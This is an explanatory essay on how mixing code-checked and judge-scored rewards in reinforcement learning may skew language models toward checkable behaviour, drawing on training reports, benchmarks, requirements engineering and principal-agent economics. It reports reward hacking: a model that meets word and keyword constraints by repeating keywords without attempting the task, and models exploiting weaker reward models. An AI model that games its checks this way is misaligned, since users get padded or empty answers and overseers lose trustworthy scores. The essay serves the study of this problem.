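# Does rewarding mechanically verifiable constraints skew training toward checkable behavior?

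## How do checkable and fuzzy instructions become training rewards?

Instruction following is a language model's ability to do what a user asks, in the way the user asks. Developers improve it largely through reinforcement learning. The model produces responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Part of the score often comes from a short program that counts words or searches for a keyword. Another language model supplies the rest by rating qualities such as tone, clarity and usefulness. It is an open question whether this mixture pushes models toward whatever a program can check, at the expense of other qualities.

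The prompt "Explain to a five-year-old how solar panels work, in a simple, friendly and imaginative way, in at least 160 words" combines a request, to explain solar panels, with constraints, which are the conditions on the answer. "At least 160 words" is a checkable constraint because a short program can decide whether an answer meets it. "Simple", "friendly" and "imaginative" are fuzzy constraints because deciding whether an answer meets them takes judgment. Papers usually call checkable constraints "hard" or "verifiable" and fuzzy ones "soft". *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025), for example, classifies length, format and keyword constraints as hard and all others as soft.

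### How scores change a model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can give different responses. Earlier stages of training set the probabilities by having the model imitate first a large amount of ordinary text and then example answers. Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers, only a way to score the model's responses.

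For the solar-panel prompt, the software samples a group of responses and scores each one. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on an open model of the same name, gives a group size of 16. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities, so that tokens in the better-scored responses become slightly more likely and tokens in the worse-scored ones slightly less likely. A training run repeats this hundreds or thousands of times with new prompts.

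The score is the algorithm's only information about what was good in a response. Suppose the reward covers only length, and one of the 16 responses is warm and accurate but fails the length check at 158 words. It scores 0, and training makes its warm phrasing slightly less likely, along with everything else in it. Under GRPO (group relative policy optimization), now the usual algorithm, a response counts as good only if it scores above the average of its own group. If all 16 responses pass the length check, the check provides no training signal on that prompt. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a filter that removes such groups.

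### Where the score comes from

A program that decides whether a response meets a constraint is a code verifier. For the 160-word minimum it takes three lines of Python:

```python
def long_enough(response):
    words = response.split()
    return 1 if len(words) >= 160 else 0
```

The function splits the response at each space, counts the pieces and returns 1 or 0. It takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same text. Reinforcement learning with an automatic check as its reward is called RLVR, for "verifiable rewards". *PaperSearchQA* (2026) describes it as a loop of generating, verifying and reinforcing, in which the check applies only to the final output and no person labels the steps in between. The method became established in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare an answer with the known solution or run the code against tests. When applied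 to constraints like the word minimum, it is called IF-RLVR, where "IF" stands for instruction following.

Even the length check depends on a choice about what counts as a word. The function counts "sun-powered" as one word, and it also counts a dash with spaces around it as a word. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, concede that very few instructions are completely verifiable. Their example is an email that must end with a fixed postscript. If the model puts the postscript in bold, the formatting marks make an exact text match fail, although any reader would say the model had complied.

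For "friendly" there is no comparable function. A programmer could try one that looks for exclamation marks and the word "you". "You would not understand this anyway!" has both. "Imagine the roof wearing a big dark hat that drinks sunshine" has neither. More programming effort would not close the gap, because nobody has written down a condition on the characters of a text that friendly texts meet and unfriendly ones fail. Zhou and colleagues say much the same of "write with a funny tone", and they left such instructions out of their benchmark for that reason. (Requirements engineering, which has long had to turn wishes like "easy to use" into something an engineer can test, has its own account of what is missing.)

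Developers therefore use models to score fuzzy constraints. The older method is to train a reward model on people's preferences between pairs of responses, so that it can give any response a single score. Reinforcement learning against that score is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model would give the solar-panel answer one score that combines friendliness, accuracy and length, and nobody could tell from the score which of them had raised or lowered it.

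An LLM judge is a language model that receives the response along with a question, such as whether the tone is friendly, and returns a verdict. A rubric breaks the question up. It is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, which a judge usually grades one at a time. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents that search for sources and write reports, a judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4, the software rescales that to a number *s* between 0 and 1, and the rubric reward is the average weighted by importance:

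*R* = (Σ *w*·*s*) / (Σ *w*)

Suppose a rubric for the solar-panel prompt gives weight 3 to saying that the panel turns sunlight into electricity, 2 to using words a small child knows, 1 to a friendly tone and 1 to an imaginative comparison. A response that scores 4, 3, 4 and 0 out of 4 on these gets a reward of (3 + 1.5 + 1 + 0) / 7, or about 0.79. Leaving out the comparison lowers the reward by 1/7, and a developer can change the size of that reduction by changing the weight.

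Before training, Peng and colleagues tested whether a judge model could check every constraint, including length. They gave verifiers pairs of responses, one of which broke a constraint, and asked them to pick the better one. When the broken constraint was hard, code picked correctly 60.6% of the time and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model acting as judge, 31.5%. When it was soft, code picked correctly 13.2% of the time and the judge 48.1%. Several of these figures are below the 50% expected from chance, presumably because a verifier earns no credit for scoring both responses the same. The judge did especially badly on length and keywords because language models count poorly. These results support using code for hard constraints and a judge for soft ones, but the combined reward is much less reliable for friendliness, which the judge often scores wrongly, than for length, which code nearly always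 scores correctly.

Fuzzy instructions also take more compute to score than checkable ones. Peng and colleagues ran QwQ-32B on eight GPUs to score responses, and each batch took about 180 seconds, roughly 80% of the time of each training step. This gives a developer with a fixed budget a reason to prefer constraints that code can check.

### What IFEval and IFBench measure

The two main benchmarks for instruction following consist entirely of checkable constraints. One of them, IFEval, has 25 constraint templates, including "answer with at least / around / at most N words", a ban on commas, a fixed closing phrase and output in JSON, a standard data format. Zhou and colleagues built its 541 prompts by attaching one to three randomly chosen constraints to a base prompt, using a language model to remove illogical combinations and rephrase the rest for variety, and then editing the results by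 hand. A model's score is either the share of constraints it meets or the share of prompts on which it meets all of them, and each score has a strict and a loose version. The loose version also checks the response with its bold and italic marks, first line and last line removed, in every combination, and accepts it if any variant passes. This accepts an email that fails the strict check only because its postscript is in bold, but it also accepts a 170-word answer to "at most 160 words" if the first line is a ten-word greeting.

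In 2023 GPT-4 met every constraint on 76.9% of the IFEval prompts under strict scoring. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that two years later models with as few as two billion parameters were scoring above 80%. The team suspected that much of the gain came from familiarity with IFEval's 25 templates, so they built IFBench to test this. Its 300 prompts combine constraints from 58 new templates, in seven categories, with real user requests that had not been public before. Some of the constraints are odd, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, writing every Nth word in French, or ending every sentence with an emoji. Annotators checked that each constraint suited its request, and the team looked for samples where a model could not satisfy both. Leading models of the time, including Claude 4 Sonnet, scored below 50%.

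Scores on the benchmark have risen since, and *Olmo 3* reports 68.1 for the reasoning model Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, use the benchmark as one of twelve headline tests and report a 4.5-point gain after reinforcement learning, the smallest of the twelve.

Developers now use IFEval's constraint templates and verifiers as training rewards. Each Olmo 3 training prompt, for example, has up to five constraints, drawn from IFEval and from a separate set of 29 that Pyatkin and colleagues wrote for training. A high IFEval score may therefore reflect only practice on the same kinds of constraints. IFBench keeps its test constraints separate from the training set, so a gain there is better evidence of a general skill.

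Neither benchmark tests for "friendly", and neither program checks whether the response answers the request. A response that repeated the word "sun" 160 times would satisfy the solar-panel prompt's length constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that many constraints people actually use have no easily verifiable answer, and that some of their own are contrived. To assess what the programs don't check, researchers add a judged benchmark, most commonly AlpacaEval 2, in which an LLM rates answers to general requests.

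### How recent training reports mix the two

Recent reports describe different ways of combining code checks with judged scores. Developers may use both in the reward for a single response, apply them to different prompts within one training run, or train separate models and then combine those.

Peng and colleagues combine checkable and fuzzy instructions in the reward for a single response. Code gives the response 1 if it meets all the hard constraints and 0 otherwise, and a judge scores all the soft constraints together in the same way. The reward is the average of the two scores. A dull solar-panel answer that meets the length requirement at 200 words gets 0.5, and so does a delightful one that misses it at 120. The reward in *DEEPRUBRIC* is a weighted sum of scores for the rubric (50%), format (20%), citations (20%) and use of search (10%).

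Olmo 3 trained its reasoning models with both kinds of reward in the same run, but each response received only one kind. Of the 104,869 prompts, 30,186 carry checkable constraints, and a response to one of these earns 1 if it passes every check and 0 otherwise. Another 21,387 are general chat prompts, for which a judge, the open model Qwen3 32B, scores each response between 0 and 1, sometimes by comparing it with a reference answer. The rest are mathematics and programming prompts, which have their own verifiers. If the solar-panel prompt were in the constraint pool, its reward would depend only on the word count, and any pressure toward friendliness would have to carry over from other prompts. The Olmo team defends the mixture by saying that the judged reward keeps the model producing well-formed chat answers, after seeing runs on a single domain over-optimize for that domain.

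NVIDIA changed its arrangement within a few months. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training first with verifiable rewards across many kinds of task, then on software engineering, and finally with RLHF to improve robustness and the overall quality of interaction. For the larger Ultra model, NVIDIA ran one stage of RLVR on all tasks, including chat and safety, and then trained more than ten specialized "teacher" models. A final student model writes responses, and the relevant teacher provides a training signal for every token. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* justifies using teachers on the grounds that when one batch mixes so many kinds of task, each contributes only a few samples, and balancing them becomes hard.

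One of those teachers specializes in instruction following and factual accuracy. Programs check some of its tasks, and LLM judges check others. NVIDIA also trained this teacher on RLHF data to avoid "behavioral collapse and overfitting to training environments" and to preserve the quality of responses. The engineers evidently expected that training on constraints alone would narrow the model, but their precaution is weak evidence of how large that danger is. The same document also describes a danger with judged tasks. NVIDIA finds that as models grow more capable, they increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, especially when it is smaller than the model being trained. To address this, NVIDIA used Ultra itself to build a generative reward model, which reasons in text before it scores.

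*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further in the same direction. DeepSeek uses rule-based verifiers and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it has replaced reward models that output only a score with written rubrics, which the model being trained uses to judge its own answers. Reinforcement learning improves both the answers and the judging. DeepSeek also dropped the previous version's mixed reinforcement learning stage and now trains specialist models separately, then merges them by distillation. It says this avoids the performance loss that mixed training often causes.

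These differences limit what one experiment can show about "mixed rewards". If an experiment averages a code score and a judge score on every response, its result may not hold for Olmo 3, where no response receives both, or for a DeepSeek model that combines the two only through its teachers.

### Three degrees of a shift

"The model shifts toward checkable behavior" can mean three things, some much more serious than others, and people often treat evidence for the mildest as evidence for the most serious.

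The mildest form of skew is *unequal gains*, where the model gets no worse at either kind of constraint but improves more on checkable ones than on fuzzy ones. After training, it might meet the 160-word minimum in 95% of its answers instead of 60%, while the share a judge finds friendly rises from 60% to 65%. To show unequal gains, an experiment has to measure both kinds of constraint on the same prompts before and after training. It also has to account for different starting scores, since a score of 90% has less room to rise than one of 60%, and for frequent judge errors, which make a real improvement look smaller than it is. Showing that the code reward caused the gap also requires a comparison run with judged rewards only, because fuzzy constraints may simply be harder to learn and so lag under any reward.

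A *trade-off* is worse, because performance on the fuzzy instructions declines. The solar-panel answers now reach 160 words more often, but they are less friendly than before training, or explain the panels less well. Evidence of a trade-off must show a decline relative to the starting model or to a run of equal length without the code reward. The judge should not be the one that supplied the training reward, since the model may have learned to score well with that judge in particular. The constraint itself can also lower quality, and this effect must be separated from the effect of training. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence summary in which each word must begin with the next letter of the alphabet. Any writer who obeys will produce a poor summary, so a fair comparison gives both models the same constrained prompts. Length can have the opposite effect on measured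 quality. LLM judges tend to prefer longer responses, as the Olmo team found in its own preference data, so training on minimum word counts could raise the judged quality of text that is merely longer.

The third degree is *empty compliance*, in which a response passes the check without serving its purpose. Someone who asks for 160 words presumably wants enough explanation for the child to follow. A model that writes 80 good words and then repeats them meets the requirement without explaining anything more. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward while the intended goal is not served or gets worse. In a stark example from Pyatkin and colleagues, the prompt is a word problem about the price of flowers, with constraints that include a minimum of 972 words and several required keywords. The over-optimized model outputs a string of those keywords in bold, repeated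 over and over, and does not attempt the problem.

Average scores are a poor way to detect empty compliance, where a response passes the check without serving the constraint's purpose. If one answer in twenty degenerates into keywords while the rest get slightly better, mean quality may not move at all. Someone has to state what the constraint was for, then read a sample of passing responses from before and after training and count how many serve that purpose. A single example shows that empty compliance can happen, but the count is needed to tell how often it happens and whether training makes it more common.

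## What makes a requirement testable?

Someone has to state a constraint's purpose in a way that others can check before anyone can count how many passing answers serve it. Requirements engineering, the study of how to determine and document what a system must do, has dealt with this problem for decades, largely because of contracts. Bail (2008), in *Correlation of Types of Requirements to Verification Methods*, advises engineers to be able to show the customer that a system works, "Especially if you want to get paid". A customer and a supplier who disagree about whether a payroll system is "easy to use" cannot settle the dispute unless they agreed in advance what "easy" means.

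### What the standards ask for

The classic definition of a testable requirement comes from IEEE 830, a recommended practice for software specifications published by the professional body for electrical and electronics engineers (IEEE, 1998). As quoted in Perficient's *the requirements in iambic pentameter* (2011), it calls for a finite, "cost-effective" procedure by which "a person or machine" can establish whether the software meets the requirement.

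Because the definition includes "a person or machine", a requirement can be verifiable even if no program can decide whether it is met. The words "cost-effective" make verifiability depend on the project as well as the wording of the requirement. A trial with 200 users may be affordable for a bank's website but far too expensive for a school's ticket page. Even "friendly" could qualify if the parties agree that nine out of ten parents must find the text friendly, and if asking the parents is cost-effective.

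IEEE's own examples, which the computer scientist Meyer reproduces in *The charming naïveté of an IEEE standard*, are stricter. IEEE counts "works well", "good human interface" and "shall usually happen" as nonverifiable because nobody can define "good", "well" or "usually". Its example of a verifiable requirement is that output must appear within 20 seconds of an event 60% of the time and within 30 seconds every time.

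Meyer also objects to IEEE's listing "the program shall never enter an infinite loop" as nonverifiable on the grounds that testing it is theoretically impossible. He argues that verification includes more than testing, so the failure of one method doesn't make a requirement unverifiable. No finite set of tests can establish even a trivial requirement, such as printing back any integer the user types, because there are infinitely many integers. A proof can often establish what tests cannot, such as that a loop counting from 1 to 10 ends.

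The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 replaced IEEE 830 in 2011. Its second edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), separates two checks on requirements. Requirements verification confirms that they are well formed, and requirements validation confirms that they define the system the stakeholders intended. "At least 160 words" is a well-formed requirement, but validating it means asking whether the parent of a curious five-year-old needed that length, which a word counter cannot determine.

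*Natural Language Requirements Testability Measurement Based on Requirement Smells* (Zakeri-Nasrabadi and Parsa, 2024) quotes a related vocabulary standard that defines testability as the extent to which someone can design an "objective and feasible test", which makes it a matter of degree. *Formalizing Requirements Verification and Validation* (Carson and Noel, 2018) reports that the guide of the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) calls for proof "to the customer's satisfaction", which makes the customer the final authority. In language model training, the nearest thing to a customer is the future user, who has no part in the scoring.

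### Inspection, analysis, demonstration and test

Engineers usually choose among four verification methods, which TechTarget's *Testability requirements and verification work* attributes to the author Jeffrey Grady. In an inspection, a person or device examines the product. In an analysis, someone reasons from the product's parts and how they relate. In a demonstration, someone operates the product according to set instructions and compares the result with the plan. In a test, someone applies controlled inputs and compares the responses with the expected ones.

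A handbook chapter, O'Reilly's *4.2 PREPARE VVT PRODUCTS*, recommends analysis where the other verification methods are impossible, too expensive or unsafe, as with flying an aircraft outside its normal limits. Bail expects many requirements to need several methods together, such as a requirement that a system run for an average of 60 days between failures. A test can suggest that the system falls short but can't establish that it complies, so he would combine observed failure rates with an inspection of the built-in fault tolerance and an analysis of how the system could fail. He thinks ease of use can't be verified directly, because it involves subjective behavior that engineers often have to observe over time.

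Model training reduces these methods to two, checking by code and checking by a judge. Engineers would usually class both as inspection, since a word counter and an LLM judge each examine a finished text. (Programming tasks are an exception, because the verifier runs the model's code on test inputs.) An engineer verifying that an explanation suits a five-year-old would probably want to read it to some five-year-olds, which is a demonstration, or ask them prepared questions afterwards, which is a test. The "fuzzy" category in training therefore mixes constraints that depend on taste with constraints that someone could verify quite objectively by trying the answer out on its audience.

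### Requirement smells

Some requirements resist checking because of how their authors worded them, and software can find many of these. Femmer, Méndez Fernández and colleagues (2016), in *Rapid Quality Assurance with Requirements Smells*, adapted the programmers' term "code smell" for this purpose. A requirement smell is a sign, at a specific place in the text, that the requirement may be defective. They derived nine smells from the language criteria in ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, of which three bear most directly on testability:

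- Subjective language uses words with no objective meaning, such as "user friendly" or "easy to use".
- Loopholes limit a requirement to some undefined extent, as in "as far as possible, inputs are checked for plausibility".
- Open-ended, non-verifiable terms leave the developer a choice, as when sensors must have "sufficient" accuracy.

"Simple" and "friendly" in the solar-panel prompt are both subjective language.

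The team's tool, Smella, finds these three by looking words up in a dictionary and finds others, such as superlatives, by grammatical analysis. They ran it on specifications from the car maker Daimler, the chemical company Wacker and the web developer TechDivision, and on 51 student projects. It reported about 44 findings per thousand words. The researchers inspected 616 findings by hand to measure precision, the share that fit the definition of the smell. Precision was 0.96 for subjective language, between 0.70 and 0.81 for loopholes, non-verifiable terms and ambiguous adverbs, about 0.5 for comparatives and superlatives, and lower still for negative statements and vague pronouns. It averaged 0.59 across the smells, or 0.48 across all inspected findings.

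Average recall, the share of existing smells that the tool found, was 82%. This figure overstates recall because the researchers did not count a miss when the offending word was absent from the dictionary. Zakeri-Nasrabadi and Parsa later generated a larger dictionary automatically and, in their own comparison, raised recall by an average of 0.33 over Smella.

High precision here means that the tool applies the definition of a smell correctly, even if readers have no problem with the requirement it flags. Two practitioners at TechDivision who were shown 20 correct findings considered 65% of them relevant and would have acted on half. Femmer and colleagues also describe an earlier ambiguity detector by Gleich and colleagues. Its precision was up to 97% against a reference based mainly on written guidelines, but only 34% against the opinions of the experts whose judgment the guidelines were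 supposed to capture.

TechDivision writes its requirements as user stories, in the form "As a [role], I want [feature], so that [reason]". Across more than a thousand stories, the reason part had 64 findings per thousand words, nearly double the rate in the feature part. The practitioners did not mind, because nobody uses the reason part for testing. A parent's version of the length constraint might be "I want at least 160 words, so that my daughter gets a proper explanation". The code verifier checks the word count but not whether the explanation is proper, which makes empty compliance possible.

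### Wording and cost matter as much as kind

Engineers traditionally divide requirements into functional requirements, which concern what a system does, and quality requirements, which concern how well it does it. Many specifications label the second group "non-functional". In industrial specifications, this division doesn't match the one between checkable and vague requirements.

In *Are "Non-functional" Requirements really Non-functional?*, Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández (2016) collected 346 requirements labeled as non-functional or quality from 11 specifications by five companies. After splitting those that made several demands and excluding others, they had 530. Of these, 74.7% described the system's behavior, such as how fast it must respond, and 25.3% described how developers must represent or build it, such as the platform it must run on. About 51.5% of the 530 described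 behavior visible from outside the system, so testers could have written ordinary system tests for them. Eckhardt and colleagues conclude that a requirement's quality category should not determine how people specify or test it.

The figure of 51.5% is probably too high for the original documents, because the team excluded 56 of the 346 requirements as out of scope or too vague to understand, and no one could have tested the vague ones. Classification was also difficult. Independent raters agreed so little in a preliminary study that the researchers had to revise the scheme, and two of them eventually classified every requirement together. Wording was one reason, since "The system shall authenticate the user" counted as externally visible behavior and "the system shall contain an authentication component" counted as internal architecture, though both may describe the same login screen.

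The share of quality requirements with a numeric level also varies widely. *Testing Quality Requirements of a System-of-Systems in the Public Sector* (Larsson, Borg and Olsson, 2016) summarizes two earlier studies. Berntsson Svensson and colleagues found that 56% of the quality requirements in one company's specification were quantified, while Shahrokni and Feldt found between 5% and 45% in three specifications at another company. The wide range within the second company suggests that writing habits and effort matter, although the three documents may also have covered different qualities. Berntsson Svensson and colleagues caution that numbers do not suit every quality, and give security as an example.

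Practitioners seem to think that quality requirements (QRs) are hard but possible to test. *Views on Quality Requirements in Academia and Practice* (Vogelsang, Eckhardt and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 103 practitioners' responses to statements from the research literature. While 86% disagreed with the statement "Testing QRs is impossible", 55% agreed that most types are difficult to test properly, and only 8% denied that testing them takes a lot of time. The 86% is weaker evidence than it looks, since one successful test in a career is enough reason to reject the word "impossible". The original claim also covered only requirements "expressed in non-measurable terms", a condition the survey left out. The answers about difficulty and time are more informative because they concern cost, which is part of IEEE's definition.

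### Fit criteria

Suzanne and James Robertson, in their textbook *Mastering the Requirements Process*, give the standard remedy for a vague requirement. The analyst keeps the original description, writes down the reason for it, and adds a fit criterion, which is a measurable condition for deciding whether a solution meets the requirement. Keeping all three together lets a reader notice when the criterion no longer fits the description or the reason.

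Bail gives some examples of such rewrites. "The system shall incorporate anti-tamper features" is too vague to verify, so he changes it first to "resistant to attacks on code integrity" and then to a requirement that the system detect, resist and log every attempt to change the code. A tester can then alter some code and look for the log entry. He also rewrites "an open, highly-modular system" as one with documented interfaces and easily replaced modules of at most 50,000 lines each. Engineers can inspect the modules' size and demonstrate replaceability by swapping one in less than a week of work.

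The second rewrite also shows that a fit criterion can lose part of what the original requirement meant. A team could cut a tangled program into pieces of 49,999 lines and pass the size condition without making it usefully modular, while a well-designed module of 51,000 lines would fail. Carson and Noel give a logical form that defines both errors precisely, although they apply it to a requirement and the more detailed requirements below it. Let *A* be the need and *B* the condition that engineers check. *B* is sufficient if meeting it guarantees the need (*B* → *A*); otherwise, bad solutions can pass. *B* is necessary if the need cannot be met without it (not *B* → not *A*); otherwise, good solutions can fail.

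A 160-word minimum is a poor test of whether an explanation is adequate, because a padded answer can pass while an excellent 140-word answer fails. This may do little harm in ordinary engineering, since a conscientious supplier who knows the reason for a criterion will not exploit its flaws. A training algorithm uses only the score, so it can reward responses that meet the criterion without meeting the need behind it.

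### Two fit criteria for "simple enough for a five-year-old"

A cheap criterion for simplicity is a readability formula. The Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which J. Peter Kincaid and colleagues derived in 1975 from tests on US Navy personnel, estimates the American school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

Five-year-olds have not reached first grade, so the fit criterion could be "a grade level of at most 1". A short program can calculate the grade level of every response in a training run using very little compute. This check also catches some real failures, such as an answer full of long sentences about photovoltaic semiconductors.

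But the formula measures only the lengths of words and sentences. "Imagine the roof wearing a big dark hat that drinks sunshine" has 11 words and 15 syllables, so it gets a grade of 4.8 and fails. "Light frees a charge in the cell. The charge flows to the load" has 13 one-syllable words in two sentences, so it gets −1.3 and passes easily, though a small child would get much more from the first example. Such formulas are designed for longer passages, so these short samples exaggerate the problem, but the formula would still fail the first style and pass the second in a longer text. It also estimates how hard a text is to read, while most five-year-olds will hear the answer from an adult. Training against such a formula would favor short words and short sentences regardless of their meaning.

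A better criterion would measure what the parent cares about, which is whether children understand the answer. An adult could read it aloud to 20 five-year-olds and then ask each of them three questions, such as what the panel needs to work and what happens at night. The answer would pass if at least 16 children got two of the three right. An answer that says "drinks sunshine" can pass this test, while one that says "frees a charge" will probably fail.

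The result is noisy, though. An answer that exactly 80% of all five-year-olds would understand still fails with 20 randomly chosen children about 37% of the time, and an answer that only 60% would understand passes about 5% of the time. The test separates good answers from poor ones fairly well but is unreliable near the threshold. A larger group would reduce the noise but cost more.

Testing responses on children is too expensive for training. Each response needs 20 new children, because a child who has heard one explanation already knows something about solar panels. A prompt with 16 responses therefore needs 320 children, which at ten minutes per child takes 53 hours, and a training run has many thousands of prompts. By IEEE's definition, the requirement is verifiable for a children's book publisher, who can test a single text, but not for a developer who must score millions.

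The comprehension test has gaps too. It measures whether children understood the answer, not whether the answer was true, so a false explanation in which a tiny dragon in the panel eats sunlight and breathes out electricity might get full marks. Children who already knew about solar panels would also pass without learning anything, unless the adult also asked the questions before the reading. The criterion's writer could fix both problems by adding conditions, which would take more work to check, but meeting them all would still not be the same as explaining something well to a child.

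An LLM judge is a compromise between the two. With one model call, a developer can get a verdict on whether a five-year-old could follow the text, and the judge can take meaning into account, which the formula cannot. But this is still inspection by something other than a five-year-old, and nobody knows how well its verdicts match the children's until someone runs the expensive test on at least a sample.

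### Goals that can only be met well enough

For some goals, no set of added conditions draws a satisfactory boundary. In the 1990s, Lawrence Chung, John Mylopoulos and their colleagues developed a way of handling these goals. They called such a goal a softgoal, meaning one without a clear-cut test of whether it has been achieved. Designers cannot strictly satisfy a softgoal, but they can "satisfice" it, the economist Herbert Simon's term for meeting a goal well enough. They consider how much each design choice helps or hurts one or more softgoals, then judge whether the evidence for each goal is strong enough and the evidence against it weak enough.

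Chung and colleagues, as reported by Larsson and colleagues, say quality requirements are difficult because they are subjective, relative and interacting. "Friendly" is subjective because readers differ, and relative because the right tone for a child is wrong for a bank statement. The requirements in the solar-panel prompt also interact. Short words make an answer simpler but can make it less accurate. The dark hat makes it more imaginative but may confuse a literal-minded child. Even the checkable requirement, a minimum of 160 words, interacts with the others, since it helps thoroughness but can hurt simplicity.

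A weighted rubric also breaks a vague goal into smaller contributions, but it adds them up. If the rubric gives one point for an imaginative comparison, any comparison the judge accepts adds the point, whether or not it helps this child understand. In a softgoal analysis, the comparison would count only as evidence, and the designers could decide that it hurts this answer more than it helps. Reinforcement learning requires a score for every response, so the developer has to make those decisions before seeing the responses.

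### Prompts as requirements

Researchers have begun to treat prompts explicitly as specifications. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (Breaux and Singhal, 2026) surveys work on "prompt programming", in which a requirement is an instruction that states an essential condition or constraint on the model's output. Writing requirements then means revising the prompt until the output improves. The user leaves some requirements unstated, such as answering in the same language, and spells out others, such as correcting the grammar of an email. Programmers report that they often have to add knowledge they hadn't realized the prompt lacked.

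Prompts can also contain quality requirements, sometimes expressed as a role. One of the survey's examples tells the model to act as a "software developer who writes clean and simple code", which Femmer's dictionary approach would presumably flag as subjective. In a software project, an analyst could ask the customer what "clean" means and agree on a fit criterion. A prompt usually comes without an analyst, a stated reason or a fit criterion. A developer who turns prompts into training tasks therefore chooses the criterion on the user's behalf, and has an obvious incentive to pick one that is easy to check.

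Breaux and Singhal also warn against relying too much on the alternatives to code. They cite evaluations in which LLM judges gave biased labels and, in some settings, did only slightly better than random guessing. Human raters tend to rate fluent text as better regardless of its factual content. For generated requirements documents, Breaux and Singhal suggest measuring how useful the documents are in a later task rather than how good they seem. The comprehension test with children applies the same idea to an explanation.

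Code can therefore check some common instructions fully, several in part, and others not at all. The costs below are rough estimates for checking one answer.

| Instruction | Who or what can verify it | Cost of one check | What a literal pass could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At least 160 words" | Code | Almost nothing | Padding and repetition |
| "Reply in valid JSON" | Code | Almost nothing | Wrong or empty values in the right format |
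| "Mention sunlight" | Code | Almost nothing | The word appears but explains nothing |
| "Answer in French" | A language-detection program | Almost nothing, with occasional errors | Stilted French that no native speaker would write |
| "Write a function that sorts a list" | Code that runs tests | Seconds of computing, plus the work of writing the tests | Failures on inputs the tests leave out |
| "Cite a source for every claim" | Code for the format; a person or LLM judge for the support | Almost nothing for the format; minutes of reading per claim for the support | Real sources that do not support the claims |
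| "Summarize this without adding facts" | A person or LLM judge with the original text | One model call, or several minutes of reading | A faithful summary that omits the main point |
| "Simple enough for a five-year-old" | Code for a readability score; children for comprehension | Almost nothing for the score; hours for the children | Short words that mean nothing to a child, or a clear explanation that is false |
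| "Use a friendly tone" | An LLM judge or a panel of readers | One model call, or a few minutes per reader | Flattery and stock cheerfulness |
| "Make it funny" | The intended audience | A few minutes per reader, with much disagreement | An old joke, or one that spoils the message |

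## Why would rewarding what can be measured harm what cannot?

A training reward that scores length reliably and friendliness unreliably resembles pay for a job where the employer can measure some duties much better than others. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) introduced the standard economic model of such jobs. One of its main examples was the dispute over tying teachers' pay to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In earlier models the worker had only one task, so pay could affect only how hard the worker tried. With several tasks, pay also affects how the worker divides attention among them.

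### Two tasks and one teacher

Suppose a teacher puts effort *t*₁ into test skills and *t*₂ into thinking skills. The school pays *a*₁ for each unit of the first and *a*₂ for each unit of the second, and the effort costs the teacher

*C* = ½(*t*₁² + *t*₂² + 2*k*·*t*₁·*t*₂)

The squares make each extra unit of effort harder than the one before. The number *k* lies between −1 and 1. Work on one task makes work on the other harder if *k* is positive and easier if *k* is negative, as when marking essays for grammar also shows the teacher how the students reason.

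The teacher adds effort to each task until the next unit costs as much as it pays. That gives two conditions, *a*₁ = *t*₁ + *k*·*t*₂ and *a*₂ = *t*₂ + *k*·*t*₁, and solving them gives

*t*₁ = (*a*₁ − *k*·*a*₂) / (1 − *k*²)

*t*₂ = (*a*₂ − *k*·*a*₁) / (1 − *k*²)

The table gives the teacher's effort on test skills and then on thinking skills.

| Interaction | Both rates at 1 | *a*₂ cut to 0.6 | *a*₁ raised to 1.2 |
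|---|---|---|---|
| Competing (*k* = 0.5) | 0.67 and 0.67 | 0.93 and 0.13 | 0.93 and 0.53 |
| Independent (*k* = 0) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0.6 | 1.2 and 1 |
| Supporting (*k* = −0.5) | 2 and 2 | 1.73 and 1.47 | 2.27 and 2.13 |

Cutting the pay for thinking skills reduces the teacher's effort on them in every row. A 40% cut removes 80% of that effort when the tasks compete, and the teacher does more test preparation even though the pay for it has not changed. The same cut removes only 27% when the tasks support each other, and test preparation falls too.

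In the last column, the school pays more for test skills and the same rate as before for thinking skills. Effort on thinking skills falls from 0.67 to 0.53 if the tasks compete, stays the same if they are independent, and rises from 2 to 2.13 if they support each other. A stronger reward for the measurable task therefore reduces effort on the other task only if the two compete, which means *k* is above zero.

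### When a weaker reward works better

A school that could measure thinking skills would pay more for them. Holmstrom and Milgrom considered a school that cannot, and assumed that teachers would still teach some thinking skills because they want to. In the example, the 0.6 then represents the teacher's own satisfaction from each unit of that work, which is unpaid. At a test-skill rate of 1, the teacher again chooses 0.93 units of work on test skills and 0.13 on thinking skills.

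If measurement has no noise, the best rate for test skills is *a*₁ = *B*₁ − *k*·*B*₂, where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of one more unit of each task. With both values at 1 and *k* at 0.5, the best rate is 0.5. The teacher then puts 0.27 into test skills and 0.47 into thinking skills. The total benefit, including the teacher's satisfaction and subtracting the cost of effort, is 0.81. That total would be 0.64 at the full rate of 1 and 0.78 with no test pay. If thinking skills were worth twice as much, the best rate would be zero. With *k* at −0.5 and both values at 1, the best rate would be 1.5, which is more than test skills are worth by themselves, because paying for them also encourages the other task.

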